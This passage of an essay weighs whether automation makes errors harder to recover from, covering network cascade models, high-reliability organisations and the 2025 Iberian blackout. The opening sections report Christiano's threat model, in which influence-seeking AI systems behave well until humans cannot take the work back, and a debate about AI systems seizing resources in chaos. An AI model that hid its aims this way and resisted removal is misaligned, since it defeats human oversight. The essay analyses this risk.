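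Ordinary faults can occur at any time, and most will occur while people can still recover. If the premises about motives hold, influence-seeking systems would wait until recovery was impossible, so years of good behaviour would be poor evidence of safety. Christiano himself says the main difference from a normal accident is that a large number of capable systems would remain afterwards, and people probably couldn't get rid of them.

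In Filan and Christiano (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people could not simply take the work back from machines. People would have no other way to get it done, and the machines would be powerful enough to stop them. Only the second reason involves AI motives, so even a society whose machines were obedient could be unable to take the work back.

The argument goes furthest beyond Wiener on whether a loss can be undone. In Wiener's examples this depends on the error, but for Christiano it also depends on the society in which the error happens. The same fault might be minor in one decade and fatal in a later one.

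### The missing threshold

One reader complained in the comments on the essay that it fails to distinguish shocks that society could recover from and shocks that it couldn't. Would AI systems have to control armies, the reader asked, or just basic infrastructure? For the premises that do not involve motives, a simple condition gives part of the answer. People can recover if

reserves ≥ repair time × (1 − share of the work people can do by hand)

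Suppose a city holds ten days' supply of food, its automated deliveries stop, and repairs will take 20 days. If people can deliver 60 per cent of the normal amount by hand, the city uses up four-tenths of a day's supply each day, and its reserves will last 25 days. If they can deliver only 40 per cent, the food runs out on the 17th day of the same outage, before the repairs are finished.

Christiano's scenario therefore depends on the loss of manual fallback, the ability to do the work without the machines. He agrees that people could try to become less dependent on machines that break easily, but expects this to be very expensive. However, a partial fallback can be enough. In the example, the city survives if people can do half the work. During the ground stop, partial radio and radar coverage was enough to land the aircraft already in the air.

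Repairs may take longer as the fallback shrinks, because technicians need power, transport and communications to do their work. If automated systems provide all of these, each broken system delays the repair of the others. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gave another reason for the fallback to shrink. People who deploy an AI system now often have to understand the job it will do. If AI systems take over deployment too, fewer people will know how those jobs are done.

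Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned one of the premises about motives, arguing that the AI systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose in a catastrophe and so would have reason to police one another. Wei Dai replied that a system might expect to gain more by seizing resources in the chaos than by following the rules. He cited China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without any strong agreement to act together. Ngo still thought the outcome would depend on how well the systems could coordinate. He thought coordination would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

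Christiano told another commenter that he expected people to make AI systems safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and that the essay describes what would happen if they failed. He also warned that people who are good at stopping small failures early may never see a medium-sized one, which would leave them little reason to protect against the largest.

### Critch's companies without a culprit

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a disaster without culprits, whereas the culprits in Christiano's story are systems that seek influence. Critch, also an AI researcher, imagines software that can do a manager's job. Companies that adopt it make decisions faster, and the others fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, because waiting for people slows them down. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs no human workers.

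Consumers receive abundant cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that they were harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that reaches the same result no matter which people or machines carry out each step. His collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert says the structure of the market explains such an outcome better than any particular firm's actions do.

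Competition keeps the process going, because if one board slows its company down, a rival takes its customers. Wiener's factory owner could have saved himself by looking at his warehouse and changing the target, but an owner in Critch's story could do both and still go out of business while the web kept running without him.

Critch makes a similar point about war. In his example, two countries build systems to detect an attack and retaliate, and one system malfunctions. The result is catastrophe whether the machines retaliate automatically or people make the decision under instructions to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. Human control does little good if people have promised to do what the machine would have done.

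The weakest part of the story is its assumption that the most efficient company always wins. A reviewer of the essay observed that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation. Governments can also make rules for every company at once, which removes the penalty for slowing down. Critch expects countries with strict rules to relax them or decline, but he also cites research showing that competitors have sometimes raised their standards instead.

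Another reader argued that the largest dangers do come from the aims of AI systems, and that Critch was drawing attention away from them. The essay partly answers this, since Critch wants researchers to work on both aims and competitive pressure. He argues that giving each system better aims may be necessary, but that someone must also reduce the pressure to a tolerable level.

Lewis Hammond and colleagues treated such worries more systematically in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They divide failures among AI agents into conflict, collusion and miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way. One of their seven risk factors is network effects. Errors can spread as agents pass information along, agents can alter the network by changing whom they deal with, and similarly built agents can fail in the same way. Unlike Critch's story, the paper lists possible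 failures without claiming that any are inevitable.

### How the three conclusions fit together

Each of the three conclusions could be true without the others. An unavoidable failure may cause only minor harm, as the daily breakdowns in the FAA's network usually do. A nuclear war would be beyond recovery, but people have avoided one so far. No single party controls the price of bread in a competitive market, and that lack of control rarely hurts anyone.

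These arguments are most worrying in combination. Perrow recommends slack and loose coupling, but both cost money, and by Critch's argument a company under pressure from rivals might refuse to pay for them. Critch adds that tight couplings often need further tight couplings to patch the problems they cause. If companies kept removing slack in this way, they would also remove the reserves and manual fallback that recovery depends on in Christiano's scenario.

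Perrow's history of technology is evidence against such a steady slide. He says many systems began complex and tightly coupled, and that almost all of them became more linear or more loosely coupled over time. Air traffic control did so when separation rules and narrow routes became feasible, and flying became much safer even though airlines were competing for passengers. Perrow still thought the overall danger was growing, because people were building risky systems faster than they were making old ones safe.

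## The opposing case that quick correction keeps errors cheap

Perrow's admission that most risky systems became more forgiving over time helps Wiener's opponents. They argue that designers never foresaw much, and that machines became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and changed them. If so, a society that wants fewer disasters should spend less effort on predicting errors and more on catching them early.

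Wiener's example of a bottle factory, which wastes $1,000 for every day a mistake continues, can also support the case for quick correction. Suppose a cautious owner studies every change for months and makes only one mistake a year, but takes 180 days to notice it. He loses $180,000. A careless rival who makes 20 mistakes a year and catches each within a day loses at most $20,000. The rival loses far less despite much worse foresight, and he also learns 20 things about his factory.

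### Wildavsky's trial and error

The Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave this view its fullest defence. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter dated four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, he attacked the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. He argued that this demand rules out everything new, because nobody can know how a new thing will turn out. He thought the steam engine would have failed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and people learn from their faults to build better ones.

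Wildavsky's chapter "Anticipation versus Resilience", in *Searching for Safety* (1988), defines anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. It defines resilience as the capacity to cope with unforeseen dangers once they have appeared. Banning a suspect drug is anticipation, while an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases provides resilience.

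Anticipation requires much more knowledge than resilience does. In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain that planners must know what will happen, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience instead requires resources with many uses, such as money, skill, energy and communications.

*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990), a review of the book, reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. He still leaned towards resilience when only one condition held. A town that floods every spring should build a levee, but one that fears a new disease and doesn't know which will do better with spare hospital beds than with a warehouse full of one drug.

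He also wanted people to count the benefits they lose through caution. Suppose a new medical device would save 100 patients a year but kill five. Three more years of testing might spare 15 people, but 300 others would die without the device. Newspapers would report on few of the 300, because nobody could tell which patients it would have saved.

Wildavsky believed that wealth itself makes people safer. The Econlib article cites an estimate by Peter Huber that a 15 per cent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as well as removing every hazard from his workplace. Martin Katzman's sympathetic review for the Cato Institute, *Searching for Safety*, accepted that wealth and safety are linked on average, but not that every further gain in income makes people safer. For example, people in Utah lived much longer than people in richer Nevada.

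In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky argued that guarding against every conceivable danger costs so much that small firms cannot compete and large organisations take over. These organisations may prevent more accidents, he argued, but any accident that does happen is more likely to be catastrophic because everyone relies on the same few organisations and responds in the same way. In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, he and Elizabeth Nichols shared Perrow's distrust of added safety devices.

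The evidence for resilience is harder to separate from anticipation than Wildavsky allowed. *Carrying the Fire* quotes his comparison of a 1971 earthquake that killed few people in Los Angeles with a slightly weaker one that killed thousands in Managua a year later. He attributed the difference to wealth, which gives a society the means to recover. But when a building stays up in an earthquake because someone designed it to withstand the shock, its survival reflects anticipation.

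Short makes a similar point about public health, where government monitoring of disease helped produce the gains that Wildavsky attributed to trial and error. He also objects that the people who profit from a trial may not be the people it hurts, and that companies' short-term interests often discourage them from learning. The objection about learning is more serious for automation, because a firm that hides a fault to protect its sales keeps the lesson from everyone else who uses the same machine.

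### Collingridge's reversible choices

Trial and error limits the harm from mistakes only if people can abandon a trial that goes badly. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this difficulty the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but cannot predict its social effects. By the time the effects are clear, too much depends on the technology for anyone to change it easily. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people cannot predict the effects early on because many of them do not exist until people have built the technology, spread it widely and arranged other things around it.

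Collingridge advised people to choose options they could correct, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. With such an option, they would discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, suffer little from it in the meantime, and undo it at little expense. He also advised them to keep alternatives available.

Suppose a hospital can buy a records system for $1 million that would cost $10 million to replace, or one for $1.5 million that would cost only $1 million to replace. If the hospital has a one in five chance of having to replace whichever system it buys, the first will cost it $3 million on average and the second $1.7 million. The more expensive system is the better buy whenever the chance of replacement exceeds about one in 18. The hospital can therefore choose between them with only a rough estimate of how often such purchases go wrong, without predicting what will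 go wrong with this one.

A hospital still has to foresee the cost of replacing a system, and that cost can grow after the purchase. Staff learn the system, other hospitals exchange records with it, and suppliers write programs that work only with it. Each new dependency makes the choice harder to reverse, often without anyone intending it. Duffy's complaint that he could not cancel a network that L3Harris owned illustrates the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is hard to change once it is entrenched.

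Someone also has to decide what counts as a mistake. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling reread Collingridge's work in light of current concerns about accountability and public engagement. If only a system's owner can declare it a failure, it may harm other people for years before anyone starts to correct it.

### Aircraft carriers and control rooms

Wildavsky and Collingridge argued mainly from principle and from examples they had picked. In the 1980s, a group of Berkeley researchers, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, observed people doing dangerous work to learn how some organisations went years with very few serious accidents. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later history of this research, says they were interested in groups that might not get another trial after a first error.

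The research on carrier crews only partly supports Wildavsky, since a crew cannot learn by crashing aircraft. The crew has to learn from much smaller errors and catch them before they combine. The research does give Wiener's opponents evidence that people can do this even in tightly coupled work.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) begins with the prevailing view that most organisations of this kind will sooner or later fail spectacularly. Rochlin and colleagues observed that aircraft carrier operations are so complicated that nobody on or off the ship can know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. No central planner could therefore have foreseen everything. The crew divides the work among small groups that stay in constant contact.

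Rochlin and colleagues found that the ship's steep hierarchy became surprisingly flexible in daily work. They had expected the crew to work by the book, under a steady stream of formal orders, but even a junior sailor on the flight deck who saw a danger could stop operations without asking a superior. La Porte and Paula Consolini saw something similar among air traffic controllers, who gathered round a busy colleague's screen to help look for conflicts between aircraft. These crews seemed to switch between central and local control as the pace of work changed, although Perrow had doubted that one organisation could combine the two.

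The researchers attributed reliability to technical skill, stable procedures, a high priority on safety and close attention to small problems. Karl Weick, a psychologist who joined the research, called reliability a "dynamic non-event", because people have to keep making adjustments for nothing to happen. An outsider sees only that nothing went wrong, and may conclude that the adjustments are unnecessary.

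The habits can disappear quickly. In February 2001 the American submarine Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship and sank it, killing nine people. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, reports that a sonar operator and another technician did not question their commanding officer, although their jobs required them to, and that the crew lost its culture of reliability within hours.

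It is also hard to tell which habits matter. *Organizing for Reliability* describes a gun drill with a step that nobody could explain, until a veteran of the First World War recognised it as holding the horses. Carrier crews probably have outdated habits too, and a researcher could mistake one for a cause of safety. The same history notes that the original studies covered parts of organisations, such as flight operations, rather than whole ships.

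In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) doubt that the lessons are much use for complex, high-risk systems. One of their objections is that reliability and safety are different. A reliable part does what its designers specified, but a system made entirely of such parts can still do harm. If HPE is right that its router followed the installer's settings, the router worked reliably on 13 November 2026 and the network was still unsafe.

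They also think that carriers and control centres have unusually stable and well-understood technology. A crew that lands similar aircraft thousands of times has a chance to learn nearly everything that can go wrong, whereas a company that changes its software every week keeps making part of its experience obsolete. People on the spot also can't always see enough to decide well; the technician at El Dorado, for example, did not know about the faulty fibre line.

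Dulac and colleagues are less pessimistic than Perrow and treat safety as a problem of control. They argue that engineers should decide which conditions must never arise, who or what will prevent them, and what information that controller needs. This resembles Wiener's account of a patient with ataxia who fell for lack of information, but it demands less foresight than Wiener did, because engineers can rule out a harmful condition without foreseeing every way it could arise. A rule that no remote site may flood the FAA's network would have worked whether the fault lay in the router, its settings or the technician.

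### What trial and error needs in order to work

The careless factory owner did well because his errors were small, he saw them immediately, they happened one at a time, and none of them ruined him. If any of these conditions is missing, his advantage shrinks or disappears.

The quick corrector depends most obviously on seeing his errors. If he noticed them after 180 days, as his rival does, his 20 mistakes would cost $3.6 million. Latent defects are dangerous to him because they may produce no small errors before the large one. Backups can make this worse, because a backup that takes over smoothly gives users no reason to notice that the main system has failed.

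Errors need to be separate so that those unaffected can help and learn from what went wrong. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious software failure every year. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals fail in a typical year, and the other 990 can take their patients and check their own software for the same fault. If all 1,000 run one program that fails everywhere at once, no hospital fails in 99 years out of 100, and all of them fail in the remaining year. The average is still ten failures a year, but there are no small failures to learn from.

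The benefits of successful trials can't make up for a disaster that nobody survives. If each trial has a one in 1,000 chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about even after 700 trials. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's book, describes Wildavsky's free society as one in which very many people make small forays into the unknown and some of them come to grief. This is reassuring only as long as the harm doesn't reach everyone.

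Wiener's argument implies that automation removes these conditions. If his claim about delay is right, errors will be harder to see in time, and if his claim about reach is right, fewer will be small or survivable. Links between machines would also keep errors from staying separate. Automation would then weaken trial and error where people would most want to rely on it.

In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), Wildavsky and Sanford Weiner conceded that people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover if their environment were so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky added that he would want to limit nuclear power if it ever looked likely to dominate the energy industry, because resilience relies on variety.

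The 1978 article also explains why Wiener's remedy would be hard to follow. Possible disasters are potentially limitless, and people who prepare for all of them will run out of resources before the real one arrives. A sensible compromise is to anticipate the errors that nobody could recover from and correct the rest as they occur, though this assumes that people can tell in advance which errors are which.

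The main disagreement is therefore about facts. Wiener's side has to show that linked automated systems resemble Wildavsky's precarious environment. His opponents can reply that automation also helps people correct errors, since machines can record every fault and a manufacturer can repair a million machines overnight with a remote update. But a faulty update can spread just as quickly. Both sides could be right about losses, because errors may become rarer while each one does more damage.

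| Disputed question | Wiener's side must believe | Finding against Wiener's side | The opposing side must believe | Finding against the opposing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Links spread more harm than they absorb | Large failures become rarer or smaller as systems add links | Links bring help faster than they spread faults | Large failures grow as systems add links |
| Automatic recovery | Recovery programs often add load or repeat the fault | Such programs end most failures and rarely worsen a large one | Machines contain faults sooner than people could | Recovery programs prolong or enlarge many major failures |
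| Shared components | One flaw stops many systems, at a cost greater than the savings | Users of shared components lose less overall than users of separate ones | Wide use exposes flaws early, and one repair serves everyone | Flaws survive years of wide use and then stop many systems together |
| Human intervention | People notice too late or cannot act | People regularly stop serious faults in time | People can see trouble and have a working way to stop it | Operators had the controls but lacked the time or information to use them |
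| AI agents | Agents pass on and enlarge one another's errors | Errors become fewer as more agents handle a task | Agents catch one another's errors | Groups of agents repeat or worsen errors that one agent began |
| Record of losses | The cost of a serious error rises as automation spreads | Cost per error stays level or falls, even among the worst cases | Total losses fall relative to the work that machines do | Total losses grow faster than that work |

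## Do more connections spread failures or absorb them?

A link between two systems can carry a fault from one to the other, but it can also carry help. Wiener's side expects links to carry more faults than help, and Wildavsky's side expects the reverse. Researchers can't black out a country to test this, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, and their results conflict.

### The propagation rate

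The simplest model has only one number in it. The propagation rate, r, is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure causes r more on average, those cause r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If each failure causes an average of r further failures, the expected total from one initial failure, including the first, is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9, and 100 when r is 0.99. A small increase in r therefore adds many more failures in a system that is already fragile. Raising r from 0.10 to 0.15 adds less than a tenth of a failure, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds ten. If r is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and a cascade may continue until nothing is left to fail.

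In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) estimated the propagation rate from 14 years of power line outages at a large North American utility. They grouped outages less than an hour apart into one cascade, and split each cascade into generations wherever there was a gap of more than a minute. The 10,942 automatic outages formed 6,687 cascades, 84 per cent of which ended with the first generation. The propagation rate was 0.28, so each initial outage led to about 1.4 outages in total, counting itself.

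A grid of 614 lines absorbed most of its failures, which favours Wildavsky's side. But a few cascades were long, which the average doesn't show. If each outage had independently caused 0.28 others on average, about 76 per cent of the cascades that began with one line would have stopped there. A larger share did, so the later outages must have been concentrated in fewer, larger cascades.

Weather seems to explain part of the difference. The rate was 0.55 in cascades that involved bad weather and 0.13 in the others. However, a storm can bring down several lines within an hour without any of them affecting another, and Dobson and colleagues warn that their method counts these common-cause failures as propagation. They also classed a cascade as weather-related if any of its outages had a weather code, so longer cascades were more likely to be classed that way. The true rate in storms is probably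 lower than 0.55.

These figures describe one grid as it was, so they can't show whether extra links would have raised or lowered its rate. To answer that, researchers build artificial networks and vary the links.

### Thresholds and overloads

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), each node (a person or machine) fails when the fraction of its neighbours that have failed reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 18 per cent, a node with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20 per cent, but a node with six neighbours survives a single failure, because one in six is about 17 per cent.

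At that threshold, a single failure can spread through most of a large random network only if nodes average between about one and six links. With fewer links, the network is split into separate pieces, so the failure cannot spread far. With more links, nearly every node has enough healthy neighbours to withstand the loss of one.

Adding links therefore eventually protects a network, but a network just short of the upper limit looks safer than it is. In one set of 1,000 simulated shocks near that limit, only one spread widely, and it reached the whole network. An operator who had seen only the other 999 would have thought the network very stable, much as the 68 earlier installations seemed to show that the FAA's new routers were safe.

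Watts was thinking mainly of people who copy one another's decisions. His rule also suits a machine that can draw on any of several suppliers, but many machines need all of theirs. Suppose each supplier is out of action 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A machine that can run on any one of three suppliers will be stopped one-millionth of the time, whereas a machine that needs all three will be stopped almost 3 per cent of the time. Connecting each machine to a fourth supplier would make the first stop less often and the second stop more often.

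Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, made failure depend on load. Each node in their model can carry (1 + a) times its normal load, so a is its spare capacity. When a node fails, its traffic takes other routes, and any node that becomes overloaded also fails.

Connections can absorb a small failure but spread a slightly larger one. Suppose ten parallel power lines each carry 100 megawatts (MW) and can carry up to 120 MW. If one line fails, the other nine carry about 111 MW each and customers notice nothing. If two fail together, the remaining eight would have to carry 125 MW each, so they fail too, cutting off the whole supply.

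Motter and Lai found that networks were most vulnerable when a few nodes carried much of the load. In simulated networks of this kind with about 5,000 nodes, removing the most heavily loaded node disabled more than 3,000 others when the spare capacity was 20 per cent. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, the damage exceeded 20 per cent. A network in which every node had three links suffered no such cascade, even with only 5 per cent spare capacity. Random failures rarely did much harm in either kind of network, because a randomly chosen node usually carries little load.

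They also tried the model on a map of the power grid in the western United States. Removing the node with the highest load left less than half of the grid connected, even with double capacity. They estimated each node's load by counting how many shortest routes passed through it, but electricity doesn't flow only along the shortest route, so the result is better evidence of the danger of concentrating load than of what would happen to that grid.

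### Two networks that need each other

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled two networks that cannot work without each other, such as power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need electricity. Each node works only if its one partner in the other network works and it still has a route to the main body of its own network.

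Damage can then pass back and forth between the two networks. When some power stations fail, their partner computers stop. This cuts other computers off from the main communication network, so they stop too, along with the power stations that depend on them. Losing those stations isolates more stations, and the cycle repeats.

A single random network with an average of k links per node keeps a large connected component if more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure. For two such networks that depend on each other, the threshold is 2.4554/k. With an average of four links per node, the surviving share must be above 25 per cent for the single network and above about 61 per cent for the pair.

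The pair also collapses much more suddenly than a single network, whose main body shrinks gradually to nothing as it loses more nodes. In the pair, an initial loss of 38 per cent of the nodes leaves about 37 per cent working at the end, but a loss of 39 per cent leaves none, according to the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues.

The reason is that a small working remnant can't sustain itself. Suppose only a tenth of the nodes are still working together. A node with four random links has about a one in three chance of a link to that remnant, which would be more than enough to sustain a single network. In the pair, it needs a link to the remnant in both networks, and the chance of that is only about one in nine. Since about four in ten nodes have already failed, no more than 7 per cent of the original nodes could belong to the remnant. It therefore shrinks from 10 per cent, which makes it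 even harder to join. With four links per node, the smallest remnant that can hold together is about 31 per cent of the original network.

Near the threshold, a cascade takes many rounds to finish. Operators might therefore see a long series of small losses before the collapse and conclude that the failures were dying out. Nodes with many links also offer less protection than in a single network, because each may depend on a poorly connected node in another network.

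This result depends on two assumptions. A node stops the moment its partner stops, and the links between the networks never do any good.

### Links that carry help

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, changed both assumptions. In their model, a node that reaches its limit passes one unit of load to each neighbour, which may then reach its own limit. Most nodes usually have spare capacity, so a second network can absorb load that would otherwise spread through the first.

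Researchers simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each and varied the share of nodes that had a link to the other network. Raising this share from almost zero to about 7.5 per cent made a cascade through more than half of a network 70 per cent less likely. Adding still more links raised the chance again, partly because diverted load could return more easily. The extra links also let the networks carry more load, which made larger cascades possible.

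An owner who cared only about his own network would therefore build a moderate number of links. That would be worse for the two networks combined, because the largest cascades across both grew as links increased. When one network had less capacity than the other, the owners' interests also conflicted, because the best share of linked nodes was about 5 per cent for the weaker network and about 30 per cent for the stronger one.

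Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the laws that govern electric current. The model is also built to have a propagation rate of exactly 1, far above the average that Dobson and colleagues measured. It is more useful for showing that a moderate number of links can be best than for estimating that number.

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) used a more realistic model, based on the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, and calculated how power would shift between the lines after each failure. It then added a communication network that let a control centre detect overloaded lines and reduce generation or demand in the right places.

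Their model has three versions. In the "Ideal" version, the communication equipment keeps working during a power failure. In the "Intermediate" version, the equipment becomes more likely to fail as more local demand goes unserved. In the "Vulnerable" version, a power node shuts down as soon as its communication node fails.

In the preprint *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues found that more links made the grid more robust in the Ideal and Intermediate versions and less robust in the Vulnerable one. They also tested a version of Buldyrev's model on the Polish grid and found that the grid did best with no links.

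| Model | What the links between networks carry | Does a node stop as soon as its partner fails? | Best number of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev and colleagues, on the Polish grid | Failures only | Yes | None |
| Brummitt and colleagues | Load, which can return | No | A moderate number |
| Korkali and colleagues, Vulnerable | Control signals and failures | Yes | None |
| Korkali and colleagues, Ideal and Intermediate | Control signals | No | As many as possible |

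Useful control signals did not save the Vulnerable grid, so the assumption that matters most seems to be whether a node can keep working without its partner. Korkali and colleagues argue that power equipment usually can. A substation that loses contact with the control centre doesn't switch itself off, and most communication equipment on the grid has batteries. They note that communication failures reportedly slowed power restoration after Italy's blackout of September 2003, which would have made the blackout longer but not larger.

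Their conclusion also depends on a control centre choosing the best action from accurate measurements. If the measurements are wrong, the same links can carry a bad instruction to hundreds of places. More realistic models also do not always give more reassuring results. Korkali and colleagues found that, without a communication network, the grid was much more fragile in a model based on the physics of power flow than in one where failures spread only between neighbours.

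### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. The trade publication Digital Substation reports lost demand of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by people from operators that the blackout had not affected. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026.

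In Motter and Lai's model, equipment fails because it is overloaded, whereas many of Spain's lines were carrying too little power. A lightly loaded high-voltage line tends to raise the voltage, so a grid needs equipment that lowers it by absorbing reactive power. Reactive power is energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) explains why the grid was short of such equipment. Operators had spent part of the half-hour before the blackout calming oscillations. Their measures worked but also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Low voltage during the oscillations had also forced them to disconnect some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand and had no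 time to connect the rest.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

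Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. But each plant that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further for the remaining plants and more of them disconnected.

Some of the plants disconnected too readily. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings did not meet the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal. Spain's higher limit left little margin between a permitted voltage and one that would disconnect a generator.

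The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the blackout started an argument about Spain's reliance on renewable energy. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage rose. But some conventional generators also failed to meet voltage-control requirements. ENTSO-E named no single root cause and said that the solutions were already technically feasible, so the problem seems to be more how companies and regulators had set up the plants than renewable energy itself.

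The grid's last defence was load shedding, or cutting off some users so that the rest of the system survives. It started automatically in both countries but could not stop the collapse. ENTSO-E calls the event the first overvoltage blackout of its kind on the European system. Cutting off users helps when there is too little generation, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. This failure fits Wiener's warning that a safety device is of little value against a danger nobody has recognised.

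No Portuguese generators had disconnected by 12:33:18, yet Portugal lost all its power because its grid was joined to Spain's. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, apart from a small area of France near the border, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The links to France would probably have spread more of the disturbance north if they had stayed connected, but they helped restore power afterwards. Power Peak Digest reports that by 15:30 operators had restarted eight separate areas of Spain, which allowed them to reconnect part of the country to the European grid. They had restored Portugal's transmission system by 00:22 and Spain's by 04:00.

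The three large disconnections grew from 355 to 727 to 928 MW, so the propagation rate, measured in lost power, was above 1. The blackout was the worst on the European system in over 20 years. An average rate such as 0.28 comes almost entirely from ordinary days, so it is a poor guide to how quickly failures can spread on a day like that.

### Spare capacity, modules and islands

The ten power lines would have survived the loss of two if each had had 25 per cent to spare instead of 20. In general, a group of n equal lines that must survive the loss of m of them needs spare capacity of

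m / (n − m)

If three lines share a 300 MW load equally and must survive the loss of one, each needs 50 per cent spare capacity, so the owner has to build 450 MW in total. Ten lines need only 11 per cent each to survive one loss. More connections therefore reduce the spare capacity the owner has to pay for, provided that no more lines fail together than the owner allowed for.

An owner with 20 per cent spare capacity may also be tempted to sell it, because the network will work well without it until a line fails. Brummitt and colleagues point out that new links between grids often come with extra demand, which in their model makes the largest cascades bigger. Spreading the load more evenly may be a better investment than adding capacity everywhere, since Motter and Lai's even network needed so little spare capacity. But the owner then gives up whatever savings came from concentrating the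 load.

Spain needed spare capacity that could lower the voltage, which stronger lines would not have done. The disconnected reactors would have lowered it if anyone could have switched them on in time. ENTSO-E's recommendations include dynamic voltage control, which responds as the voltage changes, and defence plans that can handle fast changes in voltage. Such automatic equipment costs money, and someone has to choose its settings correctly.

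A designer can also divide a system into modules, which are parts with few links between them, so that a cascade in one is less likely to reach the next. But the modules can then no longer back one another up. Suppose ten towns each need one generator, and every generator is out of action 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If each town keeps its own spare, at least one town will be without power about 0.1 per cent of the time. If the towns connect their supplies and share two spares, this falls to about 0.02 per cent, and they buy eight fewer generators.

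The connected towns are better off on average unless cascades black out all ten for more than about 40 minutes a year. Even below that threshold, they might prefer separate supplies, because a town that loses power alone can get food, fuel and engineers from its neighbours.

It can also be hard to tell where one module should end, because overloads in power grids often appear far from the original failure. Korkali and colleagues note that many successive outages in the 1996 western US blackout were hundreds of miles apart. A barrier around one district would do little to stop such a cascade.

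Batteries provide partial separation more cheaply. A machine with a battery still depends on its power supply, but it can keep working for a while after the supply fails. Korkali and colleagues recommend batteries for important equipment and suggest adding them to traffic signals on major roads. Batteries need maintenance, and few would have lasted until power returned to all of Spain.

With islanding, operators keep a grid connected in normal times but split it in an emergency into islands that can each run alone, so that a collapse in one does not bring down the rest. L3Harris did something similar to the FAA's network in November 2026 when it blocked traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo. This caused little disruption because the two sites were a tiny part of the network.

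Splitting a power grid can itself cause a blackout, because each island has to balance its own generation and demand. Suppose a grid with 1,000 MW of generation and 1,000 MW of demand splits in two, and one island has 500 MW of demand but only 400 MW of generation. Operators there must immediately cut off 100 MW of demand, a fifth of the island's total. If the original fault would have died out anyway, that blackout was unnecessary, but if operators wait to find out, it may be too late to split the grid.

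Spain's operators had 24 seconds between the first large disconnection and the loss of the lines to France, so only an automatic system could have split the grid into islands in time. Each island would also have needed its own way to hold the voltage down, and without one it would probably have collapsed anyway.

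## Does automatic recovery contain failures or feed them?

Computer services, like Spain's grid, can fail too fast for people to step in, so they rely on automatic recovery. A program that gets no reply resends its request, and a program that detects a failed server sends its work to another. Both methods usually keep customers from noticing a fault, but they also add work for the machines still running when those machines have the least spare capacity.

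### How an overload outlasts its cause

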